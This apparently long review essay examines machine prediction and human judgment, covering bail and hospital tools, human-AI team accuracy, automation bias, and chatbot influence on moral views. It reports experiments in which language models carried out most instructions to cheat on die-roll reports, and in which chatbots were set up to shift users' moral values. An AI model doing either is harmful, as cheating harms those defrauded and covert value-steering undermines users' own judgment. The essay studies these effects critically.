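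The formula doesn't determine which measure a court should prefer. People who care most about the innocent may want them to face the same risk of a wrongful high score in every group. Others think defendants with the same chance of reoffending should get the same treatment, so they will prefer calibration. This is a moral disagreement about what the state owes defendants. Neither measure guarantees fairness if the records are biased. Loftus and colleagues note that if police are quicker to decide that minorities have broken parole, a tool can satisfy either measure and still preserve that bias.

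Part of this choice can be made separately from the prediction. A tool could report calibrated percentages, and a court could then set different thresholds for the two groups to bring their error rates closer together. But the court would then treat people with the same estimated risk differently because of their group, which many would consider unjust and the law may not allow.

### Setting the values in advance

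Defenders of the division of labour can accept all this and reply that people should find the values inside a prediction and set them deliberately. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) start from a social welfare function, which describes the outcomes a policymaker cares about and how much each matters, and keep it separate from the aims of whoever designs the software. Even Rudner thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about their value judgments, and that they leave those judgments to chance if they ignore them.

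The hospital software shows that this can work. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone. The change required no new statistical method and no retraining of thousands of doctors, and it cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

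Ludwig and Mullainathan helped to build a bail tool for New York City with the same idea in mind. The old tool recommended release for 32% of black defendants and 41% of white ones. The new one, whose thresholds the city government chose, recommended it for 83.9% and 83.5%. Recommending release for most people leaves less room for a gap, so the more generous thresholds probably explain part of the narrowing. Better methods can also help when records are biased. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used New York bail cases to build models that removed one form of discrimination and became more accurate, so making a model fairer doesn't always make it less accurate.

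In each of these successes, the researchers could see what the model predicted and had data on the alternative, and someone with authority over the tool was willing to change it. But companies usually keep such software secret, and the agencies that buy it often can't tell whether it solves the right problem. Remorse is not in the records, so no committee can add it by choosing a different column. Language models are even harder to change, because their developers may not know which weights produced the advice, let alone have a setting for each one.

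The reply therefore works best for a narrow, repeated decision with measurable outcomes, where outsiders can inspect the tool and a public body sets its values. There, prediction and judgment can be separated well enough for practical purposes, but only because people have worked to separate them. Whoever chose the target and the thresholds has then made much of the judgment.

### Whether predictions change their readers

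On this view, predictions also change the values of the people who read them. For example, a judge might see an estimate of the defendant's risk of rearrest at every hearing, but no estimate of how jail would affect the defendant. After a year, she might give public safety more weight than she used to, even though nobody argued that she should.

This claim needs its own evidence, and a change in the judge's decisions would not be enough. Suppose she thinks a man has a 10% chance of a new arrest and plans to release him, then reads a score that corresponds to 22% and jails him. If she would always have jailed someone at 22%, the score has changed her estimate of the risk, as a prediction is meant to, but not her values. Her values have changed only if she now jails people at a level of risk she used to accept.

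Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some judges to work with scores for several months and others to work without them. They could then give all the judges new cases with the risk stated, and compare how high the risk must be before each judge orders jail. If the two groups have the same threshold, the claim fails for those judges. If the judges who used scores have a lower threshold, a county could no longer treat their overrides as an independent check on its grid.

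## Whether people decide better with machine predictions

A county that lets judges override its release grid relies on them to notice when the grid is wrong. Researchers have tested how well people catch a machine's mistakes in hundreds of experiments, at first mostly with software that outputs a score or a label, and more recently with language models. The result to hope for is complementarity, in which a human-machine team does better than either the person or the machine alone:

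team's accuracy > the higher of the person's accuracy and the machine's accuracy

Many studies test only for a smaller gain, called augmentation, in which the person and machine together decide better than the person alone. A person can achieve this by copying a machine that is better than she is. Comparing the team with the person alone is still relevant where the law requires a human decision, as in court, because the alternative is a judge deciding without the software. A hospital that could let its software work alone also needs the team to outperform the software.

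### When overrides help

Overriding a machine's predictions raises accuracy only if the person is right more often than the machine in the cases she overrides. Suppose the machine is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person overrides it in 15. In 5 of the 15 she corrects a mistake, and in the other 10 she replaces a right answer with a wrong one. She has caught half of the machine's mistakes, but the number of right answers has fallen from 90 to 90 + 5 − 10 = 85.

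*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this for yes-or-no questions. If the machine is more accurate than the person, and the person keeps every answer they agree on, the team is more accurate than either alone exactly when the person's overrides of the machine are right more often than wrong. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when there are more than two possible answers, a team may also settle on one that neither had proposed.

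The standard rises quickly as machines improve. If *a* is the machine's accuracy, *c* is the share of its mistakes that the person corrects and *s* is the share of its right answers that she spoils, she helps only when

*c* × (1 − *a*) > *s* × *a*.

At 90% accuracy, she must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. In the example she is only four and a half times as likely (50% against 11%). If the machine were right 99% of the time, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

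Campagner and colleagues also reanalysed data from medical studies, including one in which 21 medical professionals classified heart tracings before and after seeing a simulated AI system's answer. The professionals were right 59% of the time on their own and 66% after seeing the AI's answers, while the AI was right 70% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right 71 times and wrong 102 times. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one only 12 times, so their main problem was trusting the machine too little.

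Counting right answers gives every mistake the same weight. If the 5 mistakes a person corrects are missed tumours, and the 10 she introduces are unnecessary repeat scans, a hospital may well prefer the team that scores 85. Her overrides would then be useful because of her judgment about how bad each mistake is, even though they make the predictions less accurate.

### How people misuse advice

Automation bias can lead people to follow a false prompt or to miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in a 1999 experiment with 80 students at a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, while the other half had only their instruments. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could make mistakes but that the instruments were always right. According to Aviation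 Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), these students missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid's recommendations contradicted the instruments, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

The aid still helped on the whole. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives average scores of about 89 out of 100 events with the aid and 84 without it. But the aid failed on 12 of the 100 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88. Students with the aid did hardly better than the aid alone, even though they also had perfect instruments.

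Another experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Adding a co-pilot, telling students that they must check every prompt, and showing the word "verify" beside each prompt made no significant difference. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the number of false prompts they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. These participants were students, but Aviation Today also describes a simulation in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The pilots said afterwards that such a warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

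People can also reject a machine that performs better than they do. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to use application data to forecast how well business students had done. Some participants first saw how a statistical model's forecasts compared with the real results. Everyone then chose whether their bonuses would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it.

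Across five such studies, participants who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. They lost confidence in the model after fairly small mistakes but mostly kept their confidence in people after larger ones. Feedback led many of them to abandon the better forecaster, although it is supposed to help people learn when to trust a tool.

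In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite preference, for algorithmic over human judgment. The two findings are compatible, because in the earlier experiments people who had not seen the model's results were more confident in the model than in human forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

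Anchoring is a less obvious problem. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes how people start from the machine's answer and adjust too little, partly because adjusting takes time and attention. People can also anchor on their own first answer. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw recommendations from two AI systems and forecast again, giving their first forecast about a third of the weight.

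How far people move towards a machine's recommendation also depends on what they believed beforehand. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. On average, participants moved 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. They moved furthest when they had been nearly certain of the opposite answer, whereas standard models of learning from evidence predict that people who are nearly certain will move relatively little.

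People may also fail to use what only they know. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* argues that they tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have valuable information that it lacks. In Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg, the formula puts his chance of going to the cinema at 90%, and a colleague who knows about the leg would put it at zero. An equal average gives 45%, which is far too high. On an ordinary evening, when the colleague has no extra information, averaging makes a good forecast worse by moving it towards her guess.

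When people give machine predictions too little weight, overconfidence in their own information may be a bigger reason than distrust of the machine. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found this pattern in a study of fact-checking. Researchers have found that radiologists also give AI predictions too little weight.

### What the experiments add up to

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used scoring systems and classifiers, not generative AI. On average, teams of people and machines did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or machine alone, whichever was better. That shortfall was 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. On tasks that involved creating something, such as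 a text or an image, teams did 0.19 better than the best of the two alone, although that gain could be due to chance.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the machine performed better alone. When the person was better, the team outperformed the person by 0.46, but when the machine was better, the team did worse than the machine by 0.54. The table shows two tasks (hotel reviews and birds) from an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, and two from the medical data that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed.

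| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing bowel lesions from video | 77% | 73% | 80% |

The review and bird tasks had the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and equally accurate software, so the difference probably comes from how good people were at each task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the machine is wrong. The medical data fit this idea. In three of the seven datasets, doctors and the AI together did better than either alone, and in all three the doctors had been more accurate than the AI beforehand, though only slightly in one case. This is discouraging for anyone who expects people to remain a useful check, because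 as machines improve, people will make the result worse on more tasks.

In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their review for generative AI, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The estimate of that shortfall is based on only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Leaving out unusual experiments reduces it to 0.20. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and extraction of figures, and the human authors checked only small samples. The review accepted only peer-reviewed studies, so many of the models in it are probably older than those people use now. Still, both reviews found a shortfall in largely separate sets of studies, so it is not just a fault of older software.

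Conversation with a language model may work better than one-way advice. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models. Working alone, people scored 55.5%, GPT-4o scored 71%, and a much weaker Llama model scored 39%. Conversation raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with the Llama model. People with GPT-4o also scored higher than GPT-4o alone, and people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself.

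Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to older data from 1,621 people, some of whom had seen an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Conversation is a plausible explanation for the contrast between the two datasets, because someone who can ask questions has a chance to expose a mistake, but the contrast doesn't prove this, since the tasks and systems also differed. The people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. Those who were better at working out what the AI knew gained more from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. An organisation that chooses its most accurate experts to supervise a machine may therefore be selecting for the wrong skill.

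### Ways of combining people and machines

Asking people to decide before they see any advice should stop them from anchoring on the machine's answer. People decided first in all seven medical datasets, but the person and machine together did better than either alone in only three. None of the seven compared this order with showing the advice first, so we can't tell from them whether it helped. Recording the doctor's first answer does let a hospital count later how many overrides corrected a mistake and how many introduced one.

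Another option is for the machine to give advice only some of the time. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always advised them or sometimes stayed silent. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when it was occasional, apparently because they found it less tiring, while others tended to accept less. The experiment mainly measured acceptance. Accepting more advice was an improvement because all of it was sound, but it might not be with a machine that makes mistakes.

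Constant advice could also lead people to imitate the algorithm and lose strengths that it lacks, a tension that *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes. Without advice, participants predicted exactly zero risk in 10.5% of cases, which the algorithm never did. If people are sometimes right to see no risk, training them to copy the algorithm would remove one of their few contributions.

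In a more radical arrangement, the machine decides the clear cases alone and passes the rest to a person. Suppose the machine that is right in 90 of 100 cases has high confidence in its predictions for 80 of them, and gets 78 of those right but only 12 of the other 20. If a person decides those 20 and gets 15 right, the total rises to 93, even if she would do worse than the machine across all 100. But nobody reviews the machine's two mistakes among the 80 cases it decides alone.

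In the fact-checking study, Agarwal and Moehring found that the best policy was of this kind, with people seeing the AI's prediction in the uncertain cases. Nearly all the benefit came from deciding who handled which cases, and also showing people the predictions added almost nothing. Other evidence is thinner. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 review gave people and machines separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance. In the 2026 review, dividing the work was associated with better team performance, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain it.

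People can also limit what the machine may do. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) gives the example of a petrol station manager whose software recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager caps the price at $5.00 because the station round the corner charges $4.80. The paper's mathematical analysis implies that such limits usually don't help if the software learns well from plenty of data. They can help when the software lacks information about competitors, uses a wrong model of the market or has bad data. This is a theoretical result about pricing, but it gives a reason to ask what a person knows that the machine doesn't before letting them override it.

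A formula can also combine a person's answer with a machine's, giving more weight to the one made with more confidence. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested this with 171 neuroscience experts, who had to tell the real summary of a study from a version with altered results. Three language models from the Llama 2 family did better than the experts, but adding the experts' answers improved every combination of models they tried. When the formula ignored confidence, adding the experts' answers no longer helped reliably.

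The method works only if people and machines make different mistakes and both are more confident when they are right. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) uses the same two properties to set limits on what any team can achieve. Yáñez and colleagues deliberately left out the strongest models of the time because people can add little when their partner is far better, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger still. The expert also loses the final say because the formula decides, using her view as one input, and many people would accept that for a forecast but not for a prison sentence.

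Requiring people to write down their reasons before they see the advice might make them think harder, and would give them something to compare with the machine's answer. None of the experiments described here tested this. The closest was Skitka's instruction that students must verify each prompt, which did not significantly reduce their mistakes. That result is only weak evidence against requiring written reasons, because writing them takes more effort than glancing at a gauge.

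The evidence that explanations from the machine help is mixed. In the 2024 review, they made no significant difference to how well teams performed. In the 2026 review, they were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but this could be simply because explanations make people more likely to follow a machine that is usually right. People in Riedl and Weidmann's older dataset also had explanations, and they still did worse whenever the AI was wrong. Campagner and colleagues prefer software that shows where it is unreliable or suggests alternative answers, since a persuasive explanation can increase automation bias.

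### Decisions without an answer key

Like the older studies of formulas, nearly all these experiments have a known right answer, so they are mainly evidence about prediction. Even the moral reasoning questions that Riedl and Weidmann used had an answer key, which records what the test writers considered right. Some of the findings about attention probably also apply to moral decisions, since a judge who has stopped checking a score will miss unfairness as easily as inaccuracy.

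Judging overrides by their accuracy doesn't work when people accept the prediction but disagree with the recommendation. Suppose the software recommends jail for a man with a 22% chance of a new arrest. The judge accepts that estimate but releases him because she thinks the risk doesn't justify a month in jail. If he is arrested again, her override would count as a mistake in a study of accuracy. But she knew he might be arrested and decided that the risk was worth taking, so the arrest doesn't show that she was wrong.

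## Whether machine advice alters moral judgment

The division of labour between machines and people assumes that a judge can see an estimate of a defendant's risk without changing how much weight she gives to his liberty.

Researchers have tested that assumption with risk scores, with moral advice, and with machines that carry out a task for someone. People's decisions changed in all three cases, and there are four main explanations. A score may draw attention to whatever it measures. People may treat a machine's output as more authoritative than their own judgment. They may feel less responsible for an act that a machine carries out. Over time, they may lose practice in moral reasoning.

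### What a risk score does to the weight of risk

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment to separate changes in people's estimates of a risk from changes in how much risk they will accept. They recruited 2,140 American laypeople online. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applications for government home-improvement loans meant for people who can't get affordable bank loans. Only some participants saw a statistical model's estimate of the risk, which came without a recommendation.

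Green and Chen had a quarter of the participants estimate risks and the rest decide which defendants to detain or which applicants to refuse. They kept the tasks apart because estimating risk would make people think about it when they decided. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant to approximate what the deciders believed the risk was.

In the loan task, people who saw the model's figures put the average risk of default at 24.3%, compared with 38.5% among those who did not. Green and Chen's simulation suggests that if people's tolerance for risk had stayed the same, rejections would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9%, but they hardly changed. When people thought an applicant had a 30% chance of defaulting, they rejected the application 8.7% of the time without the model's figure and 18.8% of the time with it.

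In the bail task, people who saw the model's figures distinguished more sharply between low and high risks. Each extra 10 percentage points of estimated risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the figures and by 2.39 with them. This change reduced detention overall, but more for white defendants than for black defendants, and the gap between their detention rates grew from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points in the simulation.

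Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen the figures expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

The bail result could have occurred without any change in people's values. Green and Chen knew only what other people estimated on average, not what each decider believed. If the model's figures make people's estimates more alike, the average becomes a better guide to each person's belief, and decisions will follow it more closely. The loan result is harder to explain this way, because people became stricter at almost every level of risk. But they may have been rejecting roughly the worst fifth of applicants regardless of the numbers, in which case they had no fixed tolerance for risk that the figures could have changed.

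If scores do change how people weigh risk, the division of labour has a bigger problem than prediction error. When a tool overestimates the risk of rearrest, the court can find the error by comparing predictions with later arrests, and a developer can correct it. Court records provide no similar way to check how much risk a judge ought to accept, and her overrides would no longer be an independent check. Green and Chen point out that such a shift in how judges weigh risk would change public policy without any democratic debate.

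Attention is a plausible cause, but the experiment measured how people weighed risk and did not measure what they paid attention to. Researchers could test this by also showing some participants an estimate of the harm that detention would do, and checking whether the effect shrank.

### When the machine gives moral advice

A language model can give people direct moral advice. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers supported the sacrifice in some conversations and opposed it in others. The researchers then showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 Americans and asked them to judge either diverting a runaway trolley or pushing a man off a footbridge. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and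 others that it came from a moral adviser.

In both dilemmas, people approved of the sacrifice more often after reading advice in favour of it. In the footbridge case, the advice reversed the majority's answer. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without advice. But the answers people thought they would have given still depended on which advice they had read, so they underestimated its influence.

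These results come from the 767 participants who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice. Krügel and colleagues excluded everyone else. People who paid less attention may have been influenced less. The experiment also had no group without advice.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) compared advice from GPT-4 with no advice in Japan. Of the 111 people who received no advice, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% approved of pushing the man. Another 1,814 people each received advice on one of four questions, two of which were the trolley dilemmas. Advice changed answers about diverting the trolley, with an effect of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, but had no clear effect on answers about pushing the man. Ikeda suggests that judgments based on negative emotions are harder to influence. If so, these emotions might protect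 people from bad advice, but the American result on pushing the man suggests otherwise.

Two experiments suggest that conversation with a chatbot can affect moral judgments for weeks. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, made two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from outcomes. The 124 participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the versions a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

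Immediately after the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based version leaned towards rules by 0.90 standard deviations more than the other group, and the other group leaned towards outcomes by 0.98 standard deviations more. After two weeks, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. This first experiment used the same dilemmas each time, so some participants may have remembered their answers. A second experiment found effects on people's views of public policies.

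In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 participants, mostly young adults in Hong Kong, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view when the rating was below five and a more lenient one when it was above five. The study also included a neutral chatbot for comparison.

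Among the 26 people in the stricter comparison, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then 6.8. Ratings did not change significantly after neutral conversations. People found the two chatbots equally convincing. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer was small and inconsistent.

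Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, and in this design that shift would look like persuasion. The neutral conversations are a weak check for this effect because their average ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out the effect as an explanation.

In both studies, researchers instructed the chatbots to push people in a particular direction, so the results show what a developer could do deliberately, not how much an ordinary chatbot changes its users' values. Developers have since replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models, which may be more persuasive.

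### Argument or authority

Deferring to a machine because it seems cleverer is more troubling than changing one's mind after hearing a good argument, which is part of moral reasoning. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish people who fail to check a machine's output from people who follow it despite knowing of evidence against it. They argue that following the machine despite such evidence interferes with a person's autonomy and with the duty to exercise judgment.

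*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on deference to a robot's advice in a drone simulation, with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot told them it could be wrong.

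| When the robot disagreed | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| People changed their identification | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| People reversed the decision on whether to kill | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after it | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People who considered the robot more intelligent changed their answers more often, which is fairly direct evidence that its perceived intelligence gave its advice authority. Making the robot more humanlike had only a small effect. But the robot was advising on a factual question, whether the target was an enemy or a civilian, so a participant could fire because she now believed the target was an enemy, without valuing civilian lives any less. Participants were also less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so some reluctance to kill seems to have persisted despite the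 bad advice.

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) provides a better test of values, because the casualty figures stayed the same while the advice changed. Sixty-two American military cadets spent three months working on simulated command tasks with an adviser, a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. They then faced a written dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. They first chose without advice. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths, and afterwards recommended minimising civilian deaths instead.

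The first recommendation changed the choices of 30 cadets, or 48%. The rate was almost the same for robot and human advisers, and the overall effect was large (0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1). Of the 30 cadets who changed their choices, 28 changed again after the opposite advice. About two thirds of all the cadets ended with their original choice, and 32% ended with one that was more protective of civilians.

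The paper calls this a "moral rebound", in which people return to their own values. But the second recommendation was closer to what many cadets had chosen originally, so they may equally have been following the latest advice. The study had no group without advice and no follow-up, so it can't show how long either recommendation would have influenced them. It also can't show whether three months with the adviser mattered, because no cadets received the same advice from a stranger.

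Few cadets said they were simply obeying. Many gave reasons about total deaths or the duty to protect civilians, and one advised by the robot wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Their explanations, and the small effect of the ChatGPT label in the American trolley experiment, suggest that the content of moral advice can influence people even when they have little faith in the machine. The evidence that people defer to advice because it comes from a machine is therefore stronger for factual questions than for moral ones.

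### Handing the act to a machine

People can also behave differently when a machine acts for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 Americans report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple machine to report them.

| Who reported the rolls | How a participant could cheat | Honest participants |
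|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report a false number | about 95% |
| A machine following rules | Write a rule that changes the numbers | about 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Choose examples with false reports | about 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Turn a dial from accuracy towards profit | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Any dial setting other than full accuracy counted as cheating, which makes the last figure look especially bad. The main findings still held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

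Vague instructions seem to affect cheating more than whether the agent is a machine. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear difference between instructions for machines and for people. In a similar experiment about a tax that went to the Red Cross, participants wanted 82.9% of their income declared when the agent was a machine and 85.0% when it was a person.

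Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60% to 95%. Delegating to one of these models instead of a person therefore weakened a safeguard, because a person might have refused. An explicit ban on cheating at the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance the most.

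Köbis and colleagues think that giving a machine a vague goal lets people profit from cheating without seeing themselves as cheats. Their experiments provide direct evidence that such goals increase dishonesty. The evidence for this explanation is less direct, because questions about participants' moral emotions revealed no clear pattern. People's values may not have changed, since someone can believe that lying is wrong and still set such a goal because it doesn't feel like lying.

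*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation also improved behaviour in a game about a risk shared by a group. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that AI agents which at first increase cooperation could later make cooperative people rarer. In the model, the agents change how well people with different values fare, but not any individual's values.

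### Lost practice in moral reasoning

None of these experiments directly tests whether people get worse at moral reasoning when machines do it for them, and two weeks is little time for a skill to decline.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* offers indirect evidence from a classification task without moral content. People who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they lost its help. The mistakes did not become less frequent with practice, and they spread to ambiguous cases. This suggests that people had learned the machine's rule, not that they had forgotten how to judge. To test whether people lose skill at moral judgment through lack of practice, researchers could have some trainee judges use a machine moral adviser for a year while others worked out their own reasons, then compare how both groups reasoned about new cases without help.

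Some machines may instead improve people's reasoning. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), groups that discussed moral questions with a supportive AI teammate scored 0.86 for how well they supported or qualified their claims, compared with 0.76 for groups without AI. The score did not measure whether they reached better conclusions. An AI teammate that took the opposing side made no significant difference. Jovchevski and colleagues favour "reflection machines", which prompt people to think critically about a recommendation, but the result for the opposing teammate suggests that disagreement alone may not be enough to improve reasoning.

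### Whether professionals would respond the same way

Hypothetical dilemmas may be a poor guide to professional conduct. The Americans who judged the trolley dilemmas spent about five minutes on the task for $1.25, and no lives depended on their answers. A judge has legal training, hears from both sides and may have to defend her decision on appeal. She may also have settled views about acceptable risk, whereas someone who has never thought about bail may be easier to influence. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military targeting.

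Green and Chen reply that judges and financial professionals share many of laypeople's biases. They describe an experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a wealthier one. But the experiment didn't measure how risky the judges thought each defendant was, so it can't show whether their values changed or only their estimates of risk.

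The objection applies less to the research on dishonesty, which involved real money, although the sums were tiny. Earlier studies have linked cheating on die rolls to fare-dodging on public transport. The cadets were closer to professionals than most participants, and nearly half changed their choices. However, they were still answering a written question about hypothetical deaths.

Professional experience could weaken or strengthen the effect of a risk score. A judge might learn to keep the risk estimate separate from her view of when detention is justified, or she might come to treat risk as the main question in every case. Green and Chen's participants decided only 30 cases each, too few to show which is more likely over a career.

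## Evidence from courts

Courts have records of thousands of decisions by working judges, many of whom saw a risk score. These records are hard to interpret because they rarely show whether a judge who overrode a tool doubted its risk estimate or accepted the estimate and weighed the risk differently. Outcomes across many cases can show whether a judge is good at spotting wrong estimates, but not whether her values are right.

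### Better predictions on paper

Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to compare judges in New York City with an algorithm, but nobody knew what the jailed defendants would have done if released. They relied on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random, which means that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten that the algorithm rates as riskiest, as if they had been jailed. That leaves two groups of 80 people who were all actually released, so their later conduct is on record. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 missed court, it chose better than the strict judge did.

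A broader simulation did require guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which the researchers based on similar defendants whom judges had released. They estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law tells judges to consider. The researchers also checked violent crime and racial disparities, but these checks could not detect every other aim a judge might have. If a judge released a man so that he could look after his children, the study would still count the decision as a misjudgment of his risk.

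Ashesh Rambachan, an economist, tested whether any consistent set of values could explain a judge's decisions. If a judge regularly releases people with a 40% chance of missing court and jails others with a 15% chance, no single risk threshold can explain both decisions, however much she values liberty. Courthouse News reports his estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make such systematic prediction mistakes. The remaining judges may make mistakes too, since the test detects only mistakes that no set of values could explain.

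Testing whether a judge is inconsistent requires a moral assumption. If the people she releases are 19 and the people she jails are 40, she may think jail does more harm to the young. Before researchers can call her inconsistent, they must decide which characteristics a judge may properly consider.

### What judges did with real tools

Kentucky has used pretrial risk scores since 1976, but a law first required judges to consult them in 2011. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. Megan Stevenson found that the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. She and Jennifer Doleac conclude in a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, although the tools recommended less of it for many defendants.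 Some judges followed the recommendations closely and others hardly at all. Nobody recorded how risky the Kentucky judges thought each defendant was, so their return to old habits could reflect distrust of the scores or a different view of how much risk is acceptable.

Virginia introduced risk scores for felony sentencing statewide in 2002. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report that judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that judges' systematic departures from the recommendations suggest they had other objectives.

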